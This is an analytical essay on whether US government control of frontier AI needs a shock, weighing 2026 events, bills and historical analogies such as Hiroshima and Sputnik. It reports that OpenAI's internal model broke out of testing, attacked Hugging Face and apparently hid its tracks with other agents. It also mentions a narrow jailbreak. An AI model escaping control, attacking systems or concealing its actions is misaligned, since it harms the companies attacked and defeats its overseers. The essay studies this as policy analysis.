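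A reader objected that the researchers' reasons against a full government takeover assumed AI would remain a normal technology, and that officials who became frightened enough would find a way around the legal and financial obstacles. The researchers replied that government control would more likely grow over two to five years than jump from ordinary regulation to nationalization within months. Their reply relied partly on politics being slow, but the Soviet decree of August 1945 shows that a government with few people to consult can move much faster.

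Others have made similar predictions. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells cite Jade Leung, who forecast in 2019 that states would increasingly restrict AI developers for security reasons, especially through export controls. Her forecast came true in 2022. *AI wars*, a July 2026 Hindustan Times column, predicts that work on the most capable AI will become regulated, or even wholly subordinate to national security, while lesser models spread through the economy.

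Events up to the end of 2025 fit only half of this prediction. The government did act in small steps, with chip controls, reporting duties, defence contracts for AI companies and a share of Intel. But it also reversed some of them. It dropped the reporting duties and the worldwide licensing rule, and Trump agreed to allow sales of better chips to China in return for a share of the proceeds. Both the licensing rule and the chip limits had cost American companies sales, and Nvidia had lobbied against them. When no dramatic event has prompted a control, the firms that lose money from it can press for its repeal, and few voters will notice if they succeed.

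## The AI events of 2026 and what Washington did

In 2026 AI agents broke into a company's computers, a government order took two commercial models off the market, and a spying scandal hit the world's leading AI chipmaker. In the same months the White House issued executive orders, reached an agreement with AI companies and set up a task force. No earlier year had offered so many events for testing the missing-shock argument. But an official act that follows an event may have other causes, so it matters whether anyone well informed connected the two.

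### A contract dispute, a restricted model and a review

The year's first clash, in February and March, involved no accident or new capability. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use them for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, designated it a "supply chain risk", a label MeriTalk describes as more typical for foreign threats. Anthropic filed two lawsuits alleging illegal retaliation. The dispute led directly to the penalties, and officials used a national security label against an American AI company without waiting for a shock. But the Pentagon wanted to use AI more freely, so the episode is poor evidence that officials feared the technology.

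In April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding flaws in software, and offered it only to selected organisations through Project Glasswing. According to Leicht's *Locked Down*, the administration stopped the company when it later wanted to widen access. Officials also told OpenAI to hold off temporarily when it tried to release its GPT-5.6 models. Leicht thinks no law required either company to obey. They complied partly because they feared what the administration would do otherwise, and partly because their own products increasingly alarmed them. If his account is right, the first intervention was plainly linked to Mythos, since it concerned who could use the model.

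Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in early June, after postponing it in May. It created a voluntary scheme under which developers submit new frontier models to the government for a 30-day safety review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which runs American electronic spying and codebreaking, must define which models are powerful enough to qualify. The journalists Sanger and Volz called the scheme "full of loopholes". It does not cover open models, which anyone can download and adapt, and which Chinese companies release in large numbers.

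Leicht traces the order to Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, who became involved because small banks were worried about cyberattacks. David Sacks, an investor who had served as Trump's AI adviser, fought the first version but won only a short delay and a shorter review. Leicht's account is some evidence that fear of cyberattacks motivated the order. Mythos was an obvious reason for that fear in the spring of 2026, though it is less clear that it would have produced the order alone.

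### The directive of 12 June

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive ordering it to cut off every foreign national's access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) identifies the Commerce Department as the source. American export law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the ban also applied to foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees.

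CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* points out that the directive did not order a general shutdown. Anthropic switched the models off for all its customers because it saw no other way to be sure of complying. A company with a mass-market product could hardly set up checks on its users' nationality on a Friday evening. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises AI developers to consider whether they need such checks.

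The government cited its national security authorities but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it understood that officials believed they had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of getting past the model's safeguards. The company said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak, which essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Programmers make such requests every day, but an attacker could also use the flaws the model finds, so the fact that the request is routine does not settle whether the jailbreak was dangerous.

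Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow jailbreak should not be enough to justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier models. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted the process to be transparent, set out in statute and based on technical facts. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit, also thought the decision did not follow a clear and consistent process, and warned against "political favoritism".

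The argument about a common standard is persuasive if most frontier models have similar jailbreaks, which is likely. The claim that the evidence was thin is harder to judge, because almost everything the public knows about the government's reasons comes from Anthropic, which had a strong incentive to make them look weak.

The two sides settled the matter by negotiation. Leicht describes "agonising" rounds in which Anthropic explained and demonstrated its classifiers, programs that screen requests to a model and block dangerous ones. The administration was eventually satisfied and accepted the release of Fable 5. Leicht expects the effect to outlast the order because he thinks no sensible developer will now risk releasing a frontier model without asking first.

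### An extraordinary measure without a disaster

The June directive is the year's most important official act for the missing-shock argument. It was an extraordinary measure, an emergency order that took a leading commercial product off the market because of a reported weakness. The government acted without waiting for an AI Hiroshima. Nobody had reported an attack or a victim, and the public had seen no demonstration of what the weakness could do.

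As at the start of the bomb programme, a few officials acted on a danger that had not yet materialised, using technical information that the public could not see. They already had the legal power to act without Congress, as with the chip controls of 2022. But Roosevelt approved development only after an independent check of the physics, while in June the government seems to have acted first and examined the safeguards afterwards, which counts against it.

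A defender of the missing-shock argument could reply that Mythos Preview was the shock, since by June officials had had two months to think about a model that could find software flaws on a large scale. This is a reasonable point about the officials, but few people outside Anthropic and its partners had used Mythos. If a restricted product that most voters had never seen counts as a demonstration event, then such an event need not be as visible as Hiroshima or Sputnik, and it becomes hard to say that AI has lacked one.

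Another objection is that the directive had little to do with fear of AI. It came about three months after the Pentagon dispute and hit the same company, so officials may have used the language of security to punish that company. Leicht's explanation is that the administration overreacted because it felt left out of decisions about the model, in which case officials may have wanted a say in the company's plans. Either motive would make the directive weaker evidence of securitization, but the public record does not establish what the motive was. The directive did show that existing law was enough to take a frontier model away from its users within hours.

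The directive only denied foreigners access to two models for a time, and the administration then relented. It shows that an extraordinary measure against AI does not need a disaster first. The case doesn't settle whether full nuclear-style control needs one, because the government did not try to impose such control.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of testing, without being instructed to, and attacked the model-hosting company Hugging Face. Sanger and Volz report that the AI agents appeared to conspire to hide their tracks. METR and Redwood Research, two research groups outside OpenAI, examined what had gone wrong. The incident was far more visible than a jailbreak that officials described to one company, and it showed both a capability and a danger.

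In mid-September Sanger and Volz found "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the summer's alarms. According to Leicht, some time after the break-in the administration also declined to publish a framework for access to frontier models that the industry had long awaited. The White House would not make its main AI policymakers available to the two reporters, so the reasons for its restraint can only be inferred.

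The powers officials had used in June were poorly suited to this case. An export directive can keep a product from foreign customers, but OpenAI was still testing this model and had not put it on sale. The voluntary review created by the June order covers models nearing release, and the break-in happened before that stage. The government would have needed another legal basis, and probably a new law, to regulate what companies do inside their own laboratories.

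No foreign rival was involved either, as one American company's model had attacked another company by accident. On 10 September, when a reporter asked Trump whether he was worried about AI causing human extinction, he replied, "No, I don't have any." He was concerned that the United States would be in a very bad position if it did not win at AI. For someone who holds that view, an accident at a leading American laboratory is a reason to fix the laboratory and carry on, much as NASA did after the Apollo 1 fire.

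Trump's attitude also restrained other people. Michael Garcia, who left the federal cybersecurity agency in June, told Sanger and Volz that officials had "a fear of getting ahead of the president". He said technology executives called Trump to complain about planned policies, which were then changed or dropped. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Trump was also president when the Commerce Department acted against Anthropic. But Anthropic was in open conflict with the administration in June and may have had fewer allies to call.

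People also disagreed about what the break-in meant. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, called it "a real warning sign". Sacks dismissed the next round of warnings as a coordinated media operation to scare the public, and Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, blamed the cybersecurity industry for stirring up fear. Until then, many members of Congress had thought about AI mainly because voters disliked data centres. Most Americans had little direct reason to take a side, because no one had died and they did not use Hugging Face.

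The best explanations for the lack of a strong response seem to be that Washington had no suitable legal power and no rival. It had both in June, when it issued a directive under an export law, which concerns foreigners. The other reasons probably made a strong response less likely but did not rule it out.

### Warnings and a voluntary accord

More than 1,300 computer scientists then called on the industry to slow down and the government to step in. Their appeal deliberately echoed Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, but Einstein had privately asked for quick action. The scientists were publicly calling for restraint and trying to persuade a president who said he was not worried.

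In the second week of September Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic engineer, resigned in public, accusing the leading laboratories of professing deep concern while speeding towards superhuman systems. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for a global slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. These were securitizing moves on behalf of humanity. The people making them had unusual standing because they were describing the danger of their own products, but this also allowed critics to say that the companies were exaggerating.

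On 29 September, seventeen days after Amodei's essay, the White House announced a voluntary accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Musk's SpaceX. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vice President JD Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them. The companies would monitor their own models, and outside auditors and board committees would check compliance. The first deadlines fell at the end of the year and in January.

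The timing of the accord suggests that the warnings helped bring it about. Its content is better evidence of a link with the summer's accidents. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the internal controls must ensure that models do not enter computer systems "in unexpected ways", which is a fairly exact description of the Hugging Face break-in. The accord was therefore probably a response to the summer's events, but a mild one, because it left the controls to the companies.

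Trump also ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in its official communications. This was the opposite of a securitizing move, since The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes the new name as an attempt to repair the technology's poor public image.

### Two task forces

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). Vance and Bessent also joined (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff.

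Trump tasked the group with coordinating federal work so that America kept its lead in AI, and with consulting consumers, religious organisations and companies. These tasks do not suggest that he had come to see AI as a security problem, though the choice of an intelligence chief might. The announcement, made five days after the accord, mentioned no new legal powers, and no particular incident seems to have prompted it.

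The Justice Department set up its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October, which it announced on 5 November. According to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), another law firm's guide, the task force coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommends enforcement priorities, and deals with Clayton's group on the department's behalf. Its targets include foreign states, international criminal organisations and fraudsters. It also advises on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", and it absorbed a unit the department had created in January to challenge state AI laws.

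The memorandum documents the link by naming Clayton's group as the body the new task force will work with. The department was following the president's lead, and the summer's accidents explain this step only indirectly. Prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening or settling AI cases, but they do not appear to need its approval.

### The Nvidia allegations

On 29 October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials had concluded that Alice Huang was a Chinese intelligence asset with a close relationship to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips and already faced allegations of helping to supply restricted ones to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang acknowledged an affair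 with her and resigned on 12 November, and that Nvidia lost roughly $1 trillion in market value within days. It also reports that the board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump and Vance pressed the directors to do so.

Jensen Huang denies that he or Nvidia did anything illegal. At a Senate hearing on 3 December he conceded that smugglers had taken computers containing Nvidia chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He said Nvidia had not knowingly diverted its technology and had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. He also said he did not believe Alice Huang was a spy. The Justice Department was still investigating.

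The Commerce Department tightened its export controls twice in November. An interim rule of 16 November dealt with a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent computing power on restricted chips in overseas data centres. On 23 November the department put Megaspeed and six other companies in Southeast Asia on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to the organisations it names.

The scandal very probably explains the timing of the second measure. Commerce agents had investigated Megaspeed for months before the Justice Department took over the case in late 2025, so only the penalty was new. The only evidence linking the rental rule to the scandal is that it came 18 days after the first report, and officials may well have been working on it already. Both measures are consistent with the view that an event speeds up a response that was already possible.

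Other records show that the same department also acted in the opposite direction, approving the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers by 11 May. The approvals would let Tencent buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba half as many, although the Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. No chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China.

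Republicans and Democrats agreed on the basic meaning of the case, which they had not done after the Hugging Face break-in. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that "our national security was jeopardized" (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, accused Huang of raising profits by putting national security at risk and asked why the government had let him. Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, spoke of "willful blindness" (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

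Trump did not share this view of Huang, and the agreement in Congress did not restrain him. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of office. The committee authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in case he refused to testify. Supporters of stricter chip laws gained ground in both parties.

The Nvidia case displayed no AI capability, so it was not a demonstration event. Like the Gouzenko affair in 1946 and the arrest of Fuchs in 1950, it concerned what a rival might already have obtained. Such cases push a government towards secrecy and towards denying technology to rivals, and the November measures were of the second kind.

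### A warning about codes

On 30 November Anthropic published research in which unreleased Claude models had found a theoretical method of attacking lattice cryptography, a way of scrambling information that designers hope will resist even quantum computers. Two days later, in the last federal act before 4 December, the NSA disclosed that leading AI companies had told it of discoveries affecting some codes in current use. It said these discoveries, together with quantum computing, posed "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information.

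The NSA advised operators of national security systems to speed up their move to newer codes. It said in a separate advisory with two other agencies that AI advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat", according to ABC News' *'Do not ignore this'* (2026). Independent cryptographers who reviewed Anthropic's findings thought the attack was far from any practical use and called its scale "galactic".

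The published research may not have been the main reason for the warning. Anthropic's result slightly lowers confidence in lattice methods, which underlie some of the newer codes that the agencies recommend. In ABC News' *Tech firms back US call to upgrade encryption systems* (2026), Matthew Prince, chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, confirmed that he had been briefed and said he could not yet give all the details.

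The agency explicitly cited the discoveries as its reason for acting. As with the Frisch–Peierls memorandum, officials responded to a result on paper before anyone had used it. But they issued advice, which eight large technology companies immediately supported. A warning that costs companies little and that they can follow with ordinary engineering is much easier to issue than an order to withdraw a product.

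### The four marks on 4 December

| Mark | Position on 4 December 2026 | What changed during the year |
|---|---|---|
| Government ownership or monopoly | Not met; private companies owned the leading models | Officials gained an informal say over some releases |
| Secrecy by statute | Not met; no law made model designs secret | The government planned to classify its decisions on which models count as frontier models |
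| Crash public funding | Not met; companies and investors still paid | None of the year's main federal acts came with money on that scale |
| Denial to others | Met, with large gaps | Controls reached two finished models in June and rented computing power in November, while officials licensed chips for China |

The score is still one mark out of four, as it was at the end of 2025, but it understates what happened in 2026. The marks are based on the history of the bomb, when the American government owned the plutonium and so had no need to influence private releases of it. In 2026 officials stopped or delayed releases by companies the government did not own, and no mark in the table properly captures that power.

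This power also fell short of ownership. It rested on an order that made review voluntary, on export law, and on companies' fear of what might happen if they refused. A company with more support in the White House, or a president who lost interest, could weaken it quickly, whereas a statute like the Atomic Energy Act is much harder to undo.

### Whether Washington slept

Sanger and Volz concluded in September that the American government's approach had been "the lightest possible". They compared it with the atomic age, which produced the Atomic Energy Commission and arms control treaties, and with the aftermath of 11 September 2001, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government had to act even on a 1 per cent chance that al-Qaeda would get a nuclear weapon. Washington did little, although Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the risk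 of mass extinction within ten years was above 10 per cent.

The comparison with Cheney is somewhat unfair to Trump, because Cheney believed his own figure of 1 per cent and Trump did not believe Hubinger's 10 per cent. Many computer scientists also thought the warnings were overblown. Cheney's doctrine followed a catastrophic attack, so the contrast partly supports the view that governments need a shock before they take small probabilities seriously.

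Leicht thinks the government is taking control of AI in a way that is easy to miss. In his account, officials respond to one narrow worry after another. Each restriction starts as overreach, and critics force officials to withdraw only part of it. He expects power over AI to move to the intelligence agencies, because they can always claim to have information that others aren't allowed to see.

Later events only partly support Leicht. Trump did choose the head of the intelligence services to lead his task force. But the accord made companies and their auditors responsible for monitoring models, and outside auditing is one of the remedies Leicht recommends against a concentration of power in the state. The trend he describes also depends heavily on the June directive, and is weaker if that directive arose from a quarrel with one company.

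Both judgements are defensible because they concern different parts of the government. Sanger and Volz were right that Congress had passed no law on frontier AI and that the president publicly played down the danger. Leicht noticed that, meanwhile, a few officials in the Commerce and Treasury departments and the intelligence agencies were reviewing models and sometimes blocking them. Like the officials in the wartime bomb programme, they could act without first persuading a legislature. The lack of a shock therefore explains the inaction of Congress better than it explains the behaviour of the executive, which was active in June.

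### The year's events beside Hiroshima and Sputnik

| Event | Visible harm | A rival's involvement | Agreement on its meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 1945 | A city destroyed | Yes, as Moscow saw it | On the bomb's power, yes; on what to do about it, no |
| Sputnik, 1957 | None | Yes, the Soviet Union | On Soviet rockets, largely; on how far behind America was, no |
| Weakness in Fable 5, June 2026 | None known | None reported, though the order was aimed at foreigners | None; the company and the government disagreed |
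| Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | One company's systems | None | None |
| Nvidia allegations, October–December 2026 | Smuggled chips, with no public injury | Yes, China, if the allegations are true | In Congress, yes; between Congress and Trump, no |

In this list, the harm an event caused is a poor predictor of the official response. The strongest measure of 2026 responded to a weakness that, like Sputnik, had hurt nobody as far as anyone knows. The only AI event that year that clearly harmed someone led, at most, to a voluntary accord.

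A rival's involvement fits the record better. Sputnik and the Nvidia case both involved a rival, and in both, people who disagreed about much else accepted that the country's security was at stake. The June directive had no known foreign culprit, but its legal form treated foreigners as the problem. Five events are too few to establish this pattern, and the June directive fits it only loosely.

Sputnik was effective because it displayed a new capability and came from a rival, and no event of 2026 did both. The Hugging Face break-in displayed a new capability, but it came from an American laboratory. The Nvidia case involved China but did not demonstrate anything AI could do. If a Chinese model had done the same damage to Hugging Face, Washington would probably have responded very differently that autumn.

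## Whether the end of 2026 is too early to judge

Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that its systems had been breached. By 4 December, 141 days later, the United States had not put frontier AI under nuclear-style control. Someone who thinks governments act only after a shock can fairly reply that governments need more time than that to respond.

### How long earlier responses took

| Start | Response | Interval |
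|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima, 6 August 1945 | Atomic Energy Act, 1 August 1946 | 360 days |
| Soviet atomic test, 29 August 1949 | Hydrogen bomb decision, 31 January 1950 | 155 days |
| Sputnik, 4 October 1957 | Space Act, 29 July 1958 | 298 days |
| News of fission reaches the United States, January 1939 | Manhattan Engineer District, August 1942 | About 43 months |
| ChatGPT, 30 November 2022 | No nuclear-style control by 4 December 2026 | About 48 months so far |
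| Hugging Face disclosure, 16 July 2026 | No nuclear-style control by 4 December 2026 | 141 days so far |

The responses that ended these intervals differed in kind. The Atomic Energy Act and the Manhattan District brought nuclear-style control, or most of it. Truman's decision enlarged a programme that the state already owned, and the Space Act met none of the four marks. Speed also depended on how many people had to agree. Congress took ten to twelve months to pass each of its two laws, Truman took about five months to issue an order, and Stalin issued his decree 14 days after Hiroshima.

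Judged by elapsed time alone, 4 December 2026 is early, because none of the three shocks had produced the listed response within 141 days. The 141st day after Hiroshima was 25 December 1945, when Congress had two rival atomic energy bills before it. The 141st day after Sputnik was 22 February 1958, when ARPA existed but NASA did not.

The content of the bills is better evidence. Both bills of 1945 would have kept the production of bomb material in government hands. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill on frontier AI safety in 2026, would leave the models with the companies that build them. Congress may need more time to pass it, but more time will not make it equivalent to the Atomic Energy Act. The comparison is a little unfair, because the government already owned the plants in 1945 and would have had to give them away to make production private.

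### The starting date decides the verdict

A simple calculation shows how much depends on when the clock starts. Suppose a response is coming, its chance of arriving is the same every day until it does, and half of all such responses arrive within 12 months. Then:

chance of no response yet = 2^(−months elapsed ÷ 12)

The chance of no response in the 141 days (about 4.6 months) since the break-in is about 77 per cent, so the lack of control should be unremarkable to someone who starts counting there. Over the 48 months since ChatGPT, that chance halves four times, to about 6 per cent, which should make the lack of control surprising.

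The result also depends on the median lag.

| Median lag | No response after 141 days | No response after 48 months |
|---|---|---|
| 155 days, as after the Soviet test | 53 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 12 months | 77 per cent | 6 per cent |
| 43 months, as with fission | 93 per cent | 46 per cent |

People can reasonably disagree about whether ChatGPT was a shock. *The AI We Deserve* (Morozov and Eno, 2024) observed two years after its release that generative AI had seemed to come out of nowhere, which supports calling it one. But ChatGPT gave Washington no rival to fear. If people only learned from it that a technology existed, as they did from the news of fission in 1939, the 43-month lag is the fairer comparison, and the chance of four years passing without control is close to even. If the count instead starts from DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025, with a median lag of 12 months, the chance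 of no control by the end of 2026 is 27 per cent.

These percentages are illustrative, because the lags come from a few hand-picked cases, and the government responded in all of them. Including shocks that drew no response would make the typical wait longer or impossible to calculate. The chance of a response also varies over time, because attention fades after a shock, a bill needs months of drafting and hearings, and Congress tends to act at fixed points such as the annual defence bill.

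The calculation also assumes that a response will come eventually. Suppose someone in July thought there was a 50 per cent chance that the break-in would ever lead to nuclear-style control, with the same median delay of 12 months if it did. By 4 December they should have lowered that estimate only to about 43 per cent. Someone who gave ChatGPT the same chance of doing so in 2022 should have lowered theirs to about 6 per cent by then.

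### When "premature" excuses any outcome

Waiting is reasonable on day 141, but someone who restarts the count after each new event could wait indefinitely. In 2026 alone, a commentator could have restarted it in April with Claude Mythos Preview, in July with the break-in and in October with the Nvidia allegations. If the median response time is 12 months, the chance of no response in any four-month stretch is about 79 per cent, so someone who restarts the count every four months would never find the lack of a response surprising. Yet the chance of no response across twelve such stretches, or four years, is 6 per cent.

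Someone defending the claim that securitization needs a shock can also dismiss an event as too small, as with the internet worm of 1988. If control arrives, somebody will find an event that came shortly before it and call that the shock. If the claim fits all these outcomes, it can't be used to predict any of them, so anyone who calls a verdict premature should give a date by which the claim can be judged.

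Defining the event matters more than setting a date when testing the claim that a demonstration event is necessary. A workable definition is an event that the public hears about within days, that independent investigators attribute to AI, and that shows an ability most officials had doubted. The claim is false if a government takes over the leading models, makes their design secret by law and starts a crash programme without such an event. That could happen at any time, and no amount of waiting can rule it out.

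The claim that an event is sufficient does need a deadline. For anyone who regards the Hugging Face break-in as such an event, a sensible deadline is 3 January 2029, when the term of the Congress elected in November 2026 ends. The 12-month model gives a chance of about 18 per cent that no nuclear-style control will have followed by then. That outcome would be evidence against the claim but wouldn't be conclusive, and the chance doesn't fall below 10 per cent until November 2029. Anyone who doesn't regard the break-in as such an event should say now what it lacked, perhaps a foreign culprit or deaths, and measure the deadline from the next event that has it.

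### What falls due by February 2027

The voluntary accord of September sets the earliest deadlines. CNA reports that by 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor to monitor model safety, and announce how it will put its controls in place. The companies are to have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by the same date.

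Meeting these deadlines would be self-regulation, which is weaker than ordinary regulation because a company that missed a deadline would not be breaking any law. According to Hindustan Times' *Self-policing, internal checks*, the accord's text allows for its measures to become laws or regulations later. The auditors' findings will be a better test than their appointment, since a company can hire an auditor and then ignore the advice.

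The Super Intelligence Force's report is due next. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's guide, says the group has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. The deadline is 1 February 2027 if counted from Trump's announcement on 4 October. CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* cites a White House account that the group was formally established for 120 days at its first meeting on 15 October, which would make the deadline 12 February. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that the group's work can continue past 120 days, so a late report would not mean much.

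One question for the group is whether the law should require AI laboratories to tell the government about security breaches, hacking and attempts to get past safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Such a requirement would be ordinary regulation, like the duty of airlines to report accidents. The group's report would point towards nuclear-style control only if it recommended something like state ownership of the leading models, a law making their design secret, or a government crash programme.

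There is little sign that it will. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. Officials expected to keep managing risk mainly through industry. David Sacks, who had dismissed September's warnings as a media operation, is to lead the group's risk study. Clayton was concerned that "the risk of not being first is high". Fear of this kind led to crash programmes in the past, but in 2026 the companies were already paying for the race.

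### The chip measures in the defence bill

Denial to others is the only mark of nuclear-style control in place at the end of 2026, and the annual defence bill is its best near-term test. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to add three measures on chips to the bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed to add them. Both chambers still had to pass the bill, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century.

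The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell line for at least 18 months, and aims to stop Chinese AI firms from using such chips remotely in overseas data centres. The Chip Security Act would require a way to track exported chips or monitor stocks of them. The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over sales of chipmaking equipment to China and then apply American controls abroad.

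Brian Mast, sponsor of the House version of the Overwatch Act, likened its restrictions to those on foreign sales of military equipment, according to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026). The comparison is fair to the strength of the restrictions, but it also shows their limits, because private companies make most American weapons and sell them abroad under licence. The bill would strengthen one mark of nuclear-style control and leave the other three unmet.

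The ban on Blackwell chips might change little at first, since Trump had already said that China should not have them. A statute would mainly make the policy harder to reverse. The bill's oversight of licences may also be weaker than it sounds. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that the House version would give Congress 30 days to block certain licences by enacting a joint resolution. The president can veto such a resolution, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers.

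If the measures become law, defenders of the missing-shock argument may credit the Nvidia scandal, which probably did have an effect. In late 2025 Nvidia and the White House had persuaded Congress to drop a milder chip provision from the defence bill. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that in November 2026 sponsors of the new measures cited the scandal as a reason to pass them. But the Democrats had also just won Congress, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved the Overwatch Act by 42 votes to 2 in January, nine months before the allegations. The scandal was in any case about a suspected spy and smuggled chips, so passage would be evidence that denial can become law without a demonstration of what AI can do.

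### What the new Congress might pass

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from 3 January 2027, but Trump can still veto bills. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes the main bills on frontier models.

| Bill | Main provisions | What it would amount to |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent audits, safety assessments and incident reports; emergency orders to suspend a model | Ordinary regulation, with an extraordinary measure in reserve |
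| AI Kill Switch Act | Developers must be able to shut systems down; the government may order a shutdown after certain catastrophes | Ordinary regulation, with an extraordinary measure in reserve |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | No release of superintelligence; a pause in advanced development until a new federal agency exists | Prohibition, with none of the four marks |
| Human Control Over AI Act (planned) | No models capable of improving themselves until safeguards exist; criminal penalties for staff | Prohibition, with none of the four marks |

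The FRONTIER Act's emergency power is the most relevant to the summer of 2026. It would let the commerce secretary suspend a developer's internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", as well as its sale. The government had no obvious power to do this when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The secretary would still have to find that the risk is imminent, which may be hard before the model has done anything.

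The break-in had less to do with the bill than the timing suggests. The sponsors introduced the bill on 23 July, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the same week that news broke of the OpenAI model's role. But they had published a discussion draft on 4 June. In Kingdon's terms, the proposal was already waiting for a policy window. That window had opened only slightly, since a columnist in the Los Angeles Times' *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) found that people were largely treating the break-in as a mistake to learn from and saw no need for new laws.

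Jay Obernolte, the bill's Republican sponsor, said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on it in November and that a combined AI package could be ready for a floor vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers had no clear consensus on what a final law should include, so a vote that month looked unlikely. They also disagreed about state laws. The original draft would have overridden some of them for three years, whereas a revised outline from Lori Trahan, the bill's main Democratic sponsor, would generally let states enforce laws at least as protective as the federal one.

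The proposed bans would be far more drastic than anything Congress did after Sputnik. They would differ from nuclear-style control because the state would stop a technology without acquiring it. The criminal penalties in the Atomic Energy Act protected secrets, while Ro Khanna's planned bill would punish people for deploying unauthorised systems or disabling safeguards. A broad ban could also affect existing models. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act lists unauthorised access to secured systems among its criteria for superintelligence, and OpenAI's model had already shown that ability in July.

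If Congress passed all these bills in 2027, the score would still be one mark out of four. The bills therefore test whether Washington will regulate AI firmly, but they cannot confirm a prediction of nuclear-style control. Because a president could veto bills that Congress supports, votes in both chambers will be better evidence that Congress has been persuaded than the number of bills signed.

### The case that the decisive event is still ahead

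In his column of 22 August, *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, the historian Timothy Garton Ash (2026) wrote that he was sure the chance of some AI disaster was over 90 per cent. That forecast is very hard to refute because it gives no date or minimum size. He also quotes a more useful one from Jen Easterly, a former head of the federal cybersecurity agency, who expected a "very significant event" affecting critical infrastructure, likely within four to six months. Four to six months from the column's date is late December 2026 to late February 2027, so her forecast still had time to come true on 4 December.

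AI might also produce a demonstration without a disaster. Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported in November that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive as soon as 2027, because AI was speeding up research. Such a sudden advance would display a new capability, as Sputnik did, if the company behind it let outsiders see it.

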